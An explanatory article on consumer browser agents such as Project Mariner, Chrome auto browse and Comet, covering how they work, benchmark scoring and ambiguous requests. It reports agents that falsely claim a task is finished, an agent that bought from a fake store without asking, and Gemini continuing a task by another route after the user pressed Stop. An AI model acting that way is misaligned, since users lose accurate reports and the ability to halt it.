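# Browser-operating AI agents on multi-step consumer tasks: reliability, ambiguity and recovery from dead ends

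## How a browser agent carries out a task

A browser agent is an AI system that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates to carry out a user's request. The user describes an outcome in ordinary language, such as a restaurant reservation or a basket of groceries, and the agent works towards it on the same websites a person would use. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Perplexity and Microsoft all offer such agents. An agent that misreads a page can leave its user with the wrong order and a charge on their card, rather than just a wrong answer from a chatbot.

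Suppose a user asks a browser agent to book two seats together for tonight's concert for under $150. The agent goes through the same pages a person would to open the ticket site, look over the seat map, fill in a form and pay. But it does so through a long series of small decisions, each based on what it has just captured from the screen.

### The loop

A browser agent combines a large language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots, with a harness, the software that gives the model the page, executes its actions and sets its limits. The model produces only text, so it can write that the "Find tickets" button needs a click, but the harness has to click it. A step is one cycle in which the agent observes the page and takes one action. A trajectory is the record of all observations and actions in one attempt at a task.

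For the concert, the harness captures the ticket site's home page and passes it to the model along with the user's request. The model returns an instruction to click the search box. The harness clicks it, captures the page again and passes the new version to the model, which returns an instruction to type the name of the venue. Another cycle submits the search, and another opens the listing for tonight's show. The loop ends when the agent declares the task finished or reaches a limit on steps or time, and it can pause for the user to supply something. The agent doesn't need a complete plan at the start, but some products make one. Auto browse, the agent in Chrome, presents a plan for the user to review before it starts, according to Google's help page *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*.

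The harness can present a page as text, an image, or both, according to *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026), a proposal for securing browser agents. For text, the harness uses the document object model (DOM), which is the browser's interpretation of the page's code, and the accessibility tree, an outline of the page that browsers produce for screen readers. It numbers each element, and the model uses that number in its action, so "click 1582" clicks the button numbered 1582. For an image, the harness takes a screenshot, and the model has to work out the coordinates at which to click or type.

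If a site draws its seat map as a picture, a text-based agent may receive the whole map as one numbered element with no seats in it. A screenshot-based agent receives an image of the seats as coloured dots, but it has to click a dot only a few pixels wide by giving its coordinates. Text works better for a long price list because it can include the part of the page below the edge of the screen.

Designs also differ in where the harness runs. Perplexity's agent is built into its browser, Comet, while Browser Use, a programming framework, controls an ordinary browser from outside through automation software. Chrome's auto browse opens dedicated tabs and controls them with simulated mouse and keyboard input, while Gemini models on Google's servers process each page, according to Jacobs in *Google introduces agentic AI browsing to Chrome with "Auto Browse"*.

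An observer can easily credit the model with something that the harness did. In October 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, a model that operates interfaces through a virtual mouse and keyboard. Willison (2025) tried it in a demonstration on Browserbase's site and reported that it had solved a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that sites use to keep automated programs out. He withdrew the claim after learning that Browserbase's own software had solved the puzzle while the model was still working on it. Most hands-on reviews of browser agents could contain the same mistake, because the reviewer sees only the finished product at work.

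### What the agent cannot observe

Whether the user gets two seats depends on the backend state, which is what the ticket site's server has recorded, including which seats remain and whether the bank has accepted the card. The agent receives only the page as it was when captured, which may not match the backend state. For example, a seat that was free in the last screenshot may have been taken by the time the agent's click reaches the server.

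The model may not receive everything on the page. Iqbal points out that the accessibility tree omits hidden form fields, although the browser submits them with the rest of the form. He adds that neither an element's tag nor the accessibility tree always shows what the element does. Pages can also include content from several companies, such as a payment form in a frame served by a separate firm. Chrome's agent hides frames whose origins are unrelated to the task. This is a sensible defence against malicious content, but if such a filter misjudged a payment frame, the agent would be unable to see part of the checkout.

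A page's appearance does not establish who runs it. Iqbal describes an experiment in which researchers sent Comet to a fake Walmart online store to buy an Apple Watch. In some attempts, the agent placed the order within seconds, using the user's stored address and card, without checking with the user first.

The agent can misinterpret the concert request before it clicks anything. "Under $150" could mean the total for both tickets or the price of each, with or without booking fees, and there may be two concerts in town tonight. If the agent assumes $150 per seat, the user may pay twice what they intended even if every later step works perfectly.

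Suppose the user did mean $150 for the pair. The agent filters by price and finds that everything in that range has sold out, or that only single seats remain. It has reached a dead end, a state from which its current route cannot reach the goal. Another route may exist, such as a second ticket seller or a block of seats that the filter left out because it counts fees differently. If none does, the most useful thing the agent can do is tell the user early enough to raise the budget or make other plans.

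If the agent finds a pair of seats, many sites hold them for only a few minutes, and the agent can use up much of that time. When Google demonstrated Project Mariner, its early browser agent, it took close to twelve minutes to collect contact information for four companies, Engadget reported in *Jarvis, Google's web-browsing AI, is now officially known as Project Mariner*. A run of that length would outlast a ten-minute hold. The page may still show the seats after the server has released them, and an agent that relies on the page will then enter payment details for an empty basket.

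The last hazard is payment. The agent clicks "Pay", a thank-you message appears, and a moment later the bank declines the charge. The agent reports a successful booking. This is a false completion, meaning that the agent declares the task finished although the site never made a required change. Google's list of mistakes that auto browse can make includes "Confirming a task is done when it's not", as well as buying something without permission and putting the wrong quantity in the cart. A false completion is worse for the concertgoer than an open failure, because they may only find out at the door that they have no ticket.

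### Project Mariner, 2024 to 2026

Google unveiled Project Mariner in December 2024. *Google's latest AI will change the way we use the internet forever* (Cuthbertson, 2024) reported that the company had called it Project Jarvis internally. Google's *Introducing Gemini 2.0* presented it as an early research prototype, and the demonstration fit that label. Engadget noted that Google's Jaclyn Konzelmann prompted the agent in very specific terms and told it to "memorize" and "remember" parts of her instructions. The nine-word concert request gives an agent far less detail.

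Google DeepMind's web page *Project Mariner* described an agent that observed, planned and acted in a cycle, identifying text, code, images and forms in the browser. This implies that it used both text and screenshots. A later Android Authority report, *Google quietly kills Project Mariner as the AI agent race shifts gears* (2026), mentions only frequent screenshots, but the developer's account is more reliable on this point.

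Google opened Project Mariner to paying customers in May 2025 through AI Ultra, a new $250-a-month subscription, Android Authority reported. Users had to be adults in the United States. The agent could work on up to ten tasks at once on virtual machines, which are simulated computers separate from the user's own, according to Google's help page *How to use Project Mariner*. Users could also teach it a task by sharing their screen and explaining their reasoning as they carried it out. The software then gave them an editable list of the steps. Such a recording would settle many questions in advance for a weekly grocery order, but it would help less with the concert, where the seats and prices are new each time.

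Google had moved staff off the Mariner team by March 2026, according to a Wired report cited by Android Authority, and it closed the service on 4 May 2026. The notice on the landing page said that Mariner's "technology voyaged to other Google products" and suggested Gemini Agent for complex tasks, according to APH Networks' *Google Closes Project Mariner, Web Browsing AI Shut Down Earlier This Week* (2026), which quotes PCMag. Shopifreaks' *Google shuts down Project Mariner experimental AI agent* (2026) also names AI Mode, Google's AI-powered search feature, as a destination. Android Authority attributes the closure partly to the computing power that visual browsing uses and partly to the popularity of newer tools such as Claude Code, which can modify files and write software. This is the outlet's interpretation, and Google's notice gave neither reason.

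The link between Mariner and auto browse is looser. Google launched auto browse on 28 January 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Google Chrome's AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users*, 2026), more than three months before it closed Mariner. Jacobs writes that Mariner influenced auto browse's architecture. Shopifreaks, however, describes auto browse as an apparent response to rival products and does not list it among the places Mariner's technology moved to. Auto browse probably inherited something from Mariner, since Google built both, but how much of Mariner survives in Chrome is unclear.

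### Products in late 2026

Auto browse has since reached many more people than Mariner, which had a small audience. Google first limited it to US subscribers of its AI Pro and AI Ultra plans. In August 2026 it brought the feature to those subscribers' Android phones (Sood, 2026, *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades*). In December it added the cheaper AI Plus plan, but only in the United States and India (McNeal, 2026, *Chrome's auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*).

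Iqbal lists Comet, the Dia browser and Anthropic's Claude in Chrome as competing products, and adds that Microsoft is building agent features into Edge. OpenAI had earlier put an agent into its own browser, ChatGPT Atlas. *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* (Voorhees, 2026) describes a cloud browser that OpenAI introduced for ChatGPT Work in late August 2026, which can use sites behind a login without revealing the user's credentials to the model.

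### What happened when a task stalled

According to Google's documentation, when Mariner needed input to continue, it paused and listed the task under "Needs attention". The user opened the task and typed an answer, and the agent then resumed automatically. If a site required a password or payment details, the agent might ask the user to take over the browser. Users could also step in without being asked, to pause the task, cancel it or do part of it themselves.

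Google published little beyond this. Its help page and Google DeepMind's project page do not explain what Mariner did when a site blocked its route and no answer from the user would have helped, including whether it tried another way or when it gave up. Neither page gives a figure for how often tasks stalled. TestingCatalog reported in June 2025 that early testers complained mainly about interruptions: the agent frequently asked for permission, felt slow and needed oversight even for a basic Google search.

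More evidence is available on auto browse, which Ryan Whitwam tested for Ars Technica within weeks of its launch. Lega Nerd's *Cosa succede quando dai il pieno controllo di Chrome ad un agente* (2026) summarises his results in Italian. He asked the agent to listen to an online radio station for an hour and compile a playlist. It could not monitor a page for that long, and tended to simulate the passing of time and then stop. A ticket site that keeps buyers in a waiting room would pose much the same difficulty. When Whitwam instead told the agent to read the list of songs already on the page, it retrieved the titles. It failed to add them to YouTube Music because it did not recognise the buttons, but the same task worked at once on Spotify.

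The agent did better at shopping. On the PlayStation Store it browsed the offers, changed filters and added games to a wish list, but it kept asking for confirmation and stopped before it had finished. It also found an energy plan that met precise specifications and downloaded the paperwork within minutes. In most of the tests Whitwam had to intervene, rephrase the request or restart the task, so he did much of the recovery himself.

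When an agent stalls, the user can at least tell that something is wrong. But when Whitwam had the agent collect contacts from Gmail, it found only two and entered them incorrectly in a spreadsheet, overwriting fields and columns.

Google says that Gemini Spark, an agent that can use auto browse in the user's own Chrome, may automatically switch to a remote browser if the user's computer becomes unavailable. If a site then asks for a sign-in, the task stops until the user takes over. Pressing Stop in Chrome's side panel ends the browsing, but according to Google, Gemini then looks for another way to continue, such as the remote browser or a different tool, or abandons the task. To cancel the task completely, the user has to press Stop in Spark's own text box. Someone who pressed the side-panel button because the agent was about to buy the wrong seats could therefore find it continuing the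 task with another browser or tool.

Other companies' agents had similar trouble. The Verge tested a range of AI browsers in December 2025 and found that none performed complex tasks reliably and that users constantly had to adjust their prompts, according to The Decoder's *Google's new Chrome AI agent is supposed to book trips*.

Consumer Reports' *Should You Use an AI Browser Like ChatGPT Atlas?* describes a test closer to the concert booking, in which the reporter Nicholas De Leon asked three agents to reserve a table for two at a Mexican restaurant in Tucson. Atlas reached the final confirmation in about 90 seconds. Comet first searched for restaurants in the Caribbean, then corrected itself, and took nearly three minutes. Copilot Mode, the agent in Edge, got stuck for more than two minutes and failed, but succeeded when De Leon tried again.

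In a second task, a comparison of two laptops, Comet reported that it could not open the manufacturers' product pages and had filled in its table from other sources. De Leon doubted the data and checked it himself. A single reporter ran each agent only once or twice, so these tests show that agents sometimes correct themselves, get stuck or settle for a substitute, but not how often.

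## How success on multi-step tasks is measured, and how often agents achieve it

Researchers measure how often an agent succeeds with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for deciding whether each attempt passed. The best agent on one 2026 browser benchmark completes 2.7% of tasks, while the best agent on another from the same year completes 75.9%. Most of that gap comes from the tests rather than the agents, so a success rate means little unless the reader knows how it was measured.

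### Why long tasks fail

Suppose that the concert booking takes 20 steps, that every step has to succeed, and that the agent gets each one right 98% of the time. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so that a mistake at one step makes a mistake at the next neither more nor less likely. The chance of a completed booking is then 0.98 multiplied by itself 20 times:

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

An agent that makes a mistake once in 50 steps would fail about one in three 20-step bookings. At 95% accuracy per step, it would complete only about 36% of them (0.95²⁰).

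Repairs help a great deal. If the agent notices and fixes half of its mistakes in the 98% case, only 1% of steps do lasting damage, and 0.99²⁰ is about 82%. (This ignores the extra steps that the repairs take, which can go wrong as well.)

Twenty steps is fairly short for a task. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on everyday tasks on live websites, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's successful runs took a median of 64 browser actions. If each action succeeds 98% of the time, a 64-action task succeeds 27% of the time. To complete 90% of such tasks, the agent would need a success rate of just over 99.8% per action.

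Real errors aren't independent, though. If an agent mistakenly takes "$150" to be the price per seat, that one mistake affects every later step, however well the agent executes it. Other errors are easy to recover from, since an agent that misses a button can usually click again. The number of steps isn't fixed either. The failed runs with Sonnet 4.6 were longer than the successful ones, with a median of 120 actions, and Zhang and colleagues attribute many failures to loops in which the agent kept retrying against the same obstacle.

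The evidence on task length is mixed. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) cites a result from a simulated set of business applications, where GPT-4.1 completed 34.0% of short tasks and 2.7% of long ones. But *CAP* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of tasks that span several websites, counted the difficult actions and visual readings in each task and found high and low scores at every level. A single awkward step, such as reading a value off a chart, could make an otherwise simple task fail. Multiplying per-step success rates explains why an agent that looks competent in a short demonstration can fail at a full booking, but it is a poor way to forecast a success rate.

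### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A single success rate also hides whether the agent can do the same task twice. Two measures address this, and *Understanding AI Benchmarks*, a blog post on how to read model scores, has plain definitions of both. Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k runs. Pass^k is the chance that all k runs succeed. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, then

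pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

An agent that succeeds 70% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in three runs (pass@3) and a 34% chance of succeeding in all three (pass^3). A company could truthfully advertise the 97% figure, even though the agent would complete three weekly grocery orders without a failure only about a third of the time.

For purchases, pass^k is more useful than pass@k. A user who has an agent buy a pair of concert tickets three times, planning to keep the best result, may end up with six tickets. Pass@k makes sense when the user can compare several results before committing to one, such as three hotel shortlists.

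The formulas assume that every task is equally hard for the agent. If an agent always completes seven tasks out of ten and never completes the other three, its success rate, pass@3 and pass^3 are all 70%. Real agents fall between these two cases. Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026) covers MacAgentBench, a test of 676 tasks on Apple desktops rather than in a browser. The best setup solved 85.2% of tasks at least once in four tries and 58.6% all four times. If all the tasks had been equally hard, a setup with that pass@4 would have had a pass^4 of about 2%. So the agent could do most of the tasks nearly every time, and it failed about 15% of them on all four tries.

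The agent solved the remaining tasks, roughly 27%, on some attempts but not others. These are the worst tasks for a user, because the agent may fail at something it did successfully last week.

*ShellBench* (2026) contains 100 everyday tasks in workspaces full of files, again not in an ordinary browser. The researchers ran each task three times under identical conditions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest but completed fewer than half of the tasks in all three runs, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which relays a TechCrunch report. About 10% of attempts produced broadly the right result but broke at least one safety requirement. On one task, agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3% of attempts.

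### Deciding whether an attempt passed

The most direct way to score a concert booking is to look up the order in the ticket site's database, which a backend-state check does with a script. The MacAgentBench script, for instance, inspects files, application data and system settings at the end of each run. This method catches false completions because it doesn't rely on a thank-you page as proof of an order. Researchers can rarely use it on live sites because they don't control the servers. A script also misses errors it wasn't written to detect. If it checks only for an order of two seats at the right price, it will pass an agent that also signed the user up for a paid membership.

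Zhang and colleagues came close to this on live sites. A person first completed each task and identified the network request that would commit it, such as the one that places an order. When an agent triggers that request, the benchmark's software records the contents and blocks it before it reaches the site. The record shows, for example, which seats the agent would have bought and how many, but not whether the bank would have accepted the card.

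Reference-answer scoring compares the agent's answer with a stored one. This works well for questions with a single stable answer but poorly for shopping. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bag under $75 for a full day of backpacking. Many bags qualify, and the list changes as shops change their prices. A scorer with one stored answer would fail an agent that found a different suitable bag, and would pass an agent that recommended the stored bag after its price had risen to $90.

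A rubric splits the task into separate criteria, which makes it possible to score results that nobody predicted. The meaning of the final score depends on how researchers combine the criteria. In EverydayBench, a judge scores several components of the result from 1 to 5, and a task passes if the weighted total is at least 85% and no component scores below 3. Xu and colleagues count a success only when the agent meets every criterion. They also report partial completion, where failing a single critical criterion sets that whole branch of the rubric to zero. Huang and colleagues describe Odysseys, a benchmark of long live-web tasks that Jang and colleagues released in 2026, as applying graded checkpoints to the agent's trajectory instead of a finished product.

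Partial credit can overstate how useful an agent's work is. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) introduces KNOWS, a benchmark in which agents research a subject on the live web and turn the findings into a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. One deck produced by Comet passed 59% of its checks, but the researchers describe it as "practically unusable". Partial completion is even less useful for tasks such as booking a concert.

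Many rubrics rely on a language model to read the record of a run and decide whether it passed. These judges are inexpensive, but they make mistakes that an overall agreement rate can hide. Zhang and colleagues compared their judge with human reviewers on all 153 tasks for two models. The verdicts matched on 93.46% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 84.97% for GPT-5.4.

The published percentages for GPT-5.4, however, work out to 10 passes from the judge, 13 from the humans and 23 disagreements, so the judge and the humans didn't agree on a single pass. They agreed only on failures, which is likely to happen often when an agent fails nine times in ten. For Sonnet 4.6, the judge passed 51 runs and the humans passed 53, with 47 in common, so the judge was far more dependable there. The judge was itself Sonnet 4.6, but it doesn't seem to have favoured its own runs, since the humans passed slightly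 more of them than it did.

Cohen's kappa is a better measure because it corrects for agreement by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Huang and colleagues' rubric judge reached a kappa of 0.628 with human annotators, who reached 0.642 with each other. The judge was therefore about as reliable as a second person, although two people evidently disagree a fair amount about what counts as a good travel plan. Gill and colleagues, who combine scripts with model verdicts, report a kappa of 0.64 with an expert. Judges in other projects have done worse, and Yuan and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-4o agreed with humans about agents' runs only 68% of the time.

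### Live sites and replicas

Live websites have the pop-ups, slow pages and bot checks that a real user's agent will meet, but they also change, so tasks written for them can expire. Yuan and colleagues cite two measurements for Mind2Web, an early benchmark built from real websites. One project found that 12% of a sample of its tasks had expired within a year, and another found that nearly half of the original tasks were outdated within two years. An expired task, such as one that requires a product the shop no longer sells, counts as a failure for every agent until someone removes it.

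The results of a task can also go out of date. Huang and colleagues repeatedly scored one fixed set of agents' outputs against the live pages the agents had cited. The average score fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30, as prices, review counts and availability changed. Three agents run afresh a month apart and scored immediately showed no such decline. Delayed scoring therefore understates an agent's performance, and a month-old price comparison is less useful to a shopper.

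The alternative is a replica, an imitation website that the researchers host. Replicas don't change, researchers can check the backend state, and nobody gets charged. But replicas tend to be cleaner than the real web. Yuan and colleagues tried to fix this by having AI agents generate 934 tasks on self-contained websites and add pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays. Gemini 3 Pro completed 75.9% of the tasks. Consumer transactions, such as filling a cart, applying a coupon and checking out, tied with content moderation as the hardest of seven categories. The average success rate in each was 48.3% across 14 model configurations.

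Gemini 3 Flash scored 67.1% on WebForge's generated sites and 19.0% on ClawBench's live ones. The comparison is rough because the tasks and harnesses differ, but a lower score on live sites is what one would expect. Zhang and colleagues report that anti-bot and verification systems frequently blocked the agents.

Live benchmarks also leave out some of the real web. Xu and colleagues began with 139 websites and kept 108, because the others blocked automated access or required a login. Zhang and colleagues dropped tasks that need a code sent to a phone, a government ID check or a paid subscription. These exclusions were reasonable because both teams wanted to test agents rather than access, but the scores don't cover ordinary sites such as a ticket site that makes buyers log in and enter a phone code.

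### Why early scores looked so high

When Google introduced Project Mariner in December 2024, it reported a score of 83.5% on WebVoyager, a benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 live websites. Zhang and colleagues classify the tasks as read-only, which means that the agent looks something up and reports it. A language model judges the result from screenshots. An agent could therefore score 83.5% without ever filling in a checkout form, and without anyone confirming that its answers were right.

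Browser Use's developers had reported a success rate of about 90% on the WebVoyager benchmark. The same framework reached 30% under rigorous human evaluation on Online-Mind2Web, a 2025 benchmark with 300 tasks on 136 websites, according to Yuan and colleagues. The wider range of sites and the stricter scoring both contributed to the drop, but the two figures alone don't show how much each contributed.

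The 30% figure is for an agent from 2025 and isn't a guide to current ones. Zhang and colleagues also class Online-Mind2Web's tasks as read-only, so even a near-perfect score on it wouldn't show whether an agent can place an order.

### Recent results

EverydayBench tests the newest models. Huang and colleagues gave 77 tasks, including product comparisons, travel plans and research, to 23 combinations of model, harness and effort setting. The agents ran from the command line and used the live web, so the results reflect how well they research and present findings more than how well they click through a site. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first with 42 tasks passed (54.55%). GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each passed 38, and that gap is too small to settle which company's models are better. Of all 1,771 runs, 32.30% passed.

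The best pass rate for comparing and selecting products or services, the category closest to shopping, was 48%. In one typical failure, Claude Haiku 5.5 was asked to compare a sneaker's price at the manufacturer's shop and several big retailers, but all five offers it returned came from a single retailer. The strongest models most often lost points for adding details that the cited page didn't support. They also missed things the user obviously needed. When a user planning to buy a cabin near Asheville and rent it out asked for a market check, GPT-6 Sol never looked up whether local rules allow short-term rentals there.

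These figures may be somewhat generous because Huang and colleagues repeated any run interrupted by a crash or timeout until it finished without one. Real users would experience those interruptions as failures.

Scores on CAP are far lower. Xu and colleagues tested eight systems on 198 tasks, including five commercial products that they ran in November and December 2025. Manus, a general-purpose agent, came first at 8.0%, followed by the Fellou browser at 7.0% and Comet at 6.0%. The human participants, twelve computer science graduate students with an hour per task, scored only 10.0%. They usually failed because they overlooked one requirement in a long list.

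Competent adults fail the test nine times in ten, so it doesn't measure everyday usefulness, and Xu and colleagues prefer partial completion for comparisons. On that measure Comet scored 48.0% and the humans 35.0%. But Comet's answers were more than ten times as long as most other agents', which gave it more chances to include what the rubric required. Some of the researchers worked on CAP as interns at FellouAI, whose browser was among the products tested. This probably made little difference to the ranking, because that browser's score was close to its rivals'.

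KNOWS is stricter still, because full success requires passing every check in a task, and its tasks have about 25 checks each on average. As in the concert example, the probabilities multiply, so an agent that passed each check 90% of the time, independently, would fully complete about 7% of tasks. Comet, the best performer, passed an average of 64.7% of the checks in a task and fully completed three of the 110 tasks (2.7%).

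ClawBench is the closest of these to the concert booking, because its tasks end in an order, a reservation or an application. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3% of the 153 tasks, including 44.2% of daily-life tasks and 23.1% of travel tasks. There were 68 tasks that no model completed. The study dates from April 2026, and much stronger models have come out since, so today's best agents would probably do better.

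ClawBench's scoring rule also penalizes cautious agents. With six of the eight models, many failed runs reached the final confirmation and stopped without submitting. ClawBench counts these runs as failures, which is reasonable in a test with no user present. In a real product, though, an agent that fills the basket correctly and then waits at "Place order" has done most of what the user wanted. The 33.3% is therefore a fair estimate of how often that model finishes a task alone, but it underestimates how often the model would be of some help.

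### A capability score that isn't a success rate

*Agentic Capability Report* (Kazlauskas, 2026), published by Decodo, a company that sells web-scraping services, gives 45 tools scores out of 20. Claude for Chrome and Amazon Nova Act share first place with 18 points, while Comet has 4 and Manus has 2. TechRadar covered the research on 3 September 2026 in *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks* (Hale, 2026).

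These scores mostly measure vendors' documentation rather than test results. Decodo gave each tool up to two points for each of ten capabilities, depending on how clearly the vendor's pages described it. A tool got no points for a capability its vendor didn't advertise, even if it had it. Decodo then deducted points where its hands-on tests contradicted the vendor's claims, but only five tools lost any.

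The hands-on part is more informative, though Kazlauskas gives few details. Fellou got stuck on complex page layouts, sometimes looped and couldn't get past CAPTCHAs. Devin, which is mainly a programming agent, finished two tasks out of ten. The overall rating in Decodo's report is a poor guide to reliability, since Manus ties for last place there but had the highest success rate in CAP.

### The same model in different harnesses

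The results below show that an agent's score depends heavily on its harness as well as its model, though benchmark tables usually list models. Each row covers one model on one set of tasks.

| Model | Test and measure | Score by harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | KNOWS, checks passed (Gill and colleagues) | BrowserGym with page outline only: 13.6%; BrowserGym with screenshots added: 39.1%; Comet: 64.7% |
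| Claude Opus 4.6 | MacAgentBench, first try (Help Net Security) | Screenshots, mouse and keyboard: 39.2%; OpenClaw: 73.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, medium effort | EverydayBench, tasks passed (Huang and colleagues) | Qwen Code: 12.99%; Pi: 20.78%; Goose: 22.08% |
| GPT-6 Sol, medium effort | EverydayBench, tasks passed (Huang and colleagues) | Codex: 28.57%; Qwen Code: 32.47% |
| Muse Wonder Full | ShellBench, success rate (UA.News) | Claude Code: 38.1%; Pi: 56% |

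The KNOWS figures are the most relevant to browser agents. With the open-source BrowserGym harness, Claude Opus 4.7 did almost three times as well when it received screenshots along with the accessibility tree. This makes sense for tasks such as placing a picture on the right-hand side of a slide. Moving the same model into Comet added another 25.6 percentage points. Gill and colleagues say that commercial harnesses cope better with complicated pages and pop-up advertisements. However, they debugged their scoring scripts on Comet's output, which may have biased the scripts slightly in Comet's favor.

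On MacAgentBench, the gap comes from ready-made recipes for common chores, such as setting reminders, that are included in the open-source harness OpenClaw. On tasks that matched a recipe, Claude completed 89.4% in OpenClaw, compared with 55.9% for a plain screenshot agent. On tasks without a recipe, OpenClaw's advantage disappeared, and most models did worse with it than without it. If browser products work similarly, an agent may do much better on the common tasks its developers prepared for than on others, and demonstrations will normally feature those common tasks.

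Comparisons of harnesses can be misleading when the model's effort setting, which controls how long it can reason, differs between them. Huang and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Luna passed 32.47% of tasks in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 12.99% in Qwen Code, but they ran Codex at high effort and Qwen Code at medium. GPT-6 Sol, run at medium effort in both, passed three more tasks in Qwen Code than in Codex. In Codex, raising the effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased GPT-6 Sol's pass rate from 29.87% to 45.45%.

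Changing the harness can reverse a ranking. In ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 in the Pi harness but lost to it in Claude Code, UA.News reports. The choice of model still mattered more than the harness overall, though the harness made more difference for stronger models than for weaker ones. The researchers didn't test the proprietary harnesses of consumer products such as Meta's Muse, so a shopper who picks a browser agent because its model ranked first is relying on a result from different software.

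## How an agent recognises that a request is ambiguous

The phrase "under $150" in the concert request has more than one reading before the agent opens any pages. The agent has to recognise this before it can choose sensibly between the readings or ask the user.

Even professionally written requests can be ambiguous. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) reports an audit of WebVoyager, the benchmark on which Project Mariner scored 83.5%. Two annotators reviewed every task by hand and found that tasks were often underspecified or inconsistently worded, so agents and human annotators interpreted them differently.

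### What a request can leave open

A request is underspecified if it and the available context don't settle which outcome the user wants. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, distinguish this from linguistic ambiguity, which depends on the wording alone. "Book tonight's concert" may be underspecified for an agent that knows nothing about the user but clear to one that can read the user's calendar.

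*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which comes from a different team than EverydayBench, separates ambiguous information, which allows several reasonable readings, from missing information. It applies both categories to the goal, the context and the constraints. The examples below are for a ticket purchase.

| Part of the request | Ambiguous | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: the result the user wants | "Sort out tickets for tonight's concert" could mean buying them or only finding the best offer | The user pastes a link to the ticket site and says nothing else |
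| Context: the facts the agent needs to get there | "Tonight's concert", when there are two in town | "Book two seats together for under $150", with no event or date |
| Constraints: what the agent may do on the way | "Don't sign me up for anything", when the site requires a free account | The user doesn't want to give out a phone number but never mentions it |

In this scheme, a price limit is part of the goal because it describes the result, although most people would call it a constraint. Missing constraints are the hardest gaps to recognise. The agent can check the phrase "tonight's concert", but nothing in the request points to an unstated wish about phone numbers.

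An agent can act wrongly even when the request is clear. In an example from She and colleagues, a user asks an agent to request $30 from Daniel, and the agent uses the wrong tool and sends him money instead. An agent can also choose the right tool but fill in the wrong amount. Asking the user a question would have been pointless in both cases. The third type of error is an unjustified interpretation of an ambiguous request, as when a user tells the agent to "handle" a payment request and it pays without asking what "handle" means.

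### Gaps that only appear on the site

*ADEPTS* (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025), a framework from Meta for what agents should be able to do, ranks the ability to recognise missing information in tiers. An agent at the third tier can tell from the request alone that "book a flight" lacks necessary information. An agent at the fifth and highest tier discovers mid-task that the chosen airline's website is down and asks which other airline the user would like. The tiers describe a goal for designers and don't measure any existing agent.

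A common gap of the second kind arises when two products match the request. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) follows an agent, UI-TARS, through a shopping task, which was to find "the one" camping product weighing 0.3 lbs and put it in the cart. The first search result, a sleeping bag, weighed 0.3 lbs. The agent still went back and opened the other two results, lanterns weighing 2.5 and 3.8 lbs, before adding the sleeping bag. Stopping at the first match would have produced the same cart. But if one of the lanterns had also weighed 0.3 lbs, only an agent that kept looking would have found that the request had two answers. Recognising this type of gap therefore takes extra steps, and an agent can't open every result when there are hundreds.

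Sometimes no option meets every condition. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026) includes an instruction to select the item under $500 on a page where the only item costs $842.03. The instruction is clear, but the user still has to decide whether to raise the budget or drop the purchase.

Other mismatches look like gaps in the request, but the agent doesn't need to ask the user about them. *EVIDENT* (2026) tests agents on requests whose everyday wording differs from a site's labels, or whose conditions follow from the user's situation. "Compact furniture for occasional guests" implies something that doubles as a bed and fits a small room. A competent agent can work this out and then check the product pages. *HATS* (2026) describes confusion that comes from the interface, such as a "+" button that creates a folder on one screen and adds a contact on another. Asking the user wouldn't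 help much with this kind of confusion.

Since gaps can appear at any point, an agent has to keep checking for them. *Morae* (2025), an agent that pauses to let the user make choices, has its underlying model write and answer a list of questions about possible ambiguities at each important step. It is also instructed to apply the conditions the user has already given, for example by sorting on price, before it pauses. This order makes sense because a filter may leave only one product, in which case there is nothing to ask.

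### Ways of estimating uncertainty

An agent can use a numerical uncertainty score instead of a list of questions. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) sorts the methods for producing such a score into four families.

A language model assigns a probability to each token, or piece of a word, that it writes, and low probabilities can indicate doubt. Developers can also sample several answers to the same question and measure how much they disagree. If the agent interprets the concert budget as "per ticket" four times out of ten and "for both" the other six, the request is probably unclear. Another option is to train a separate model on labelled examples to predict errors. The simplest approach is to ask the model how confident it is.

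Matsnev argues that only the last of these is practical for developers who rent a model through a commercial interface. They usually can't see the probabilities or the model's internals, and sampling N answers at every step multiplies the cost by N. The argument applies less to a company such as Google, which runs its browser agent on its own models.

A model's stated confidence may be inaccurate. Matsnev compared GPT-5.1's stated confidence with its success rate and found it overconfident with every prompting method on every benchmark. The average gap ranged from 24 to 66 percentage points. A stated confidence of 90% therefore can't be read as a 90% chance of success, although a lower number may still mean a riskier attempt.

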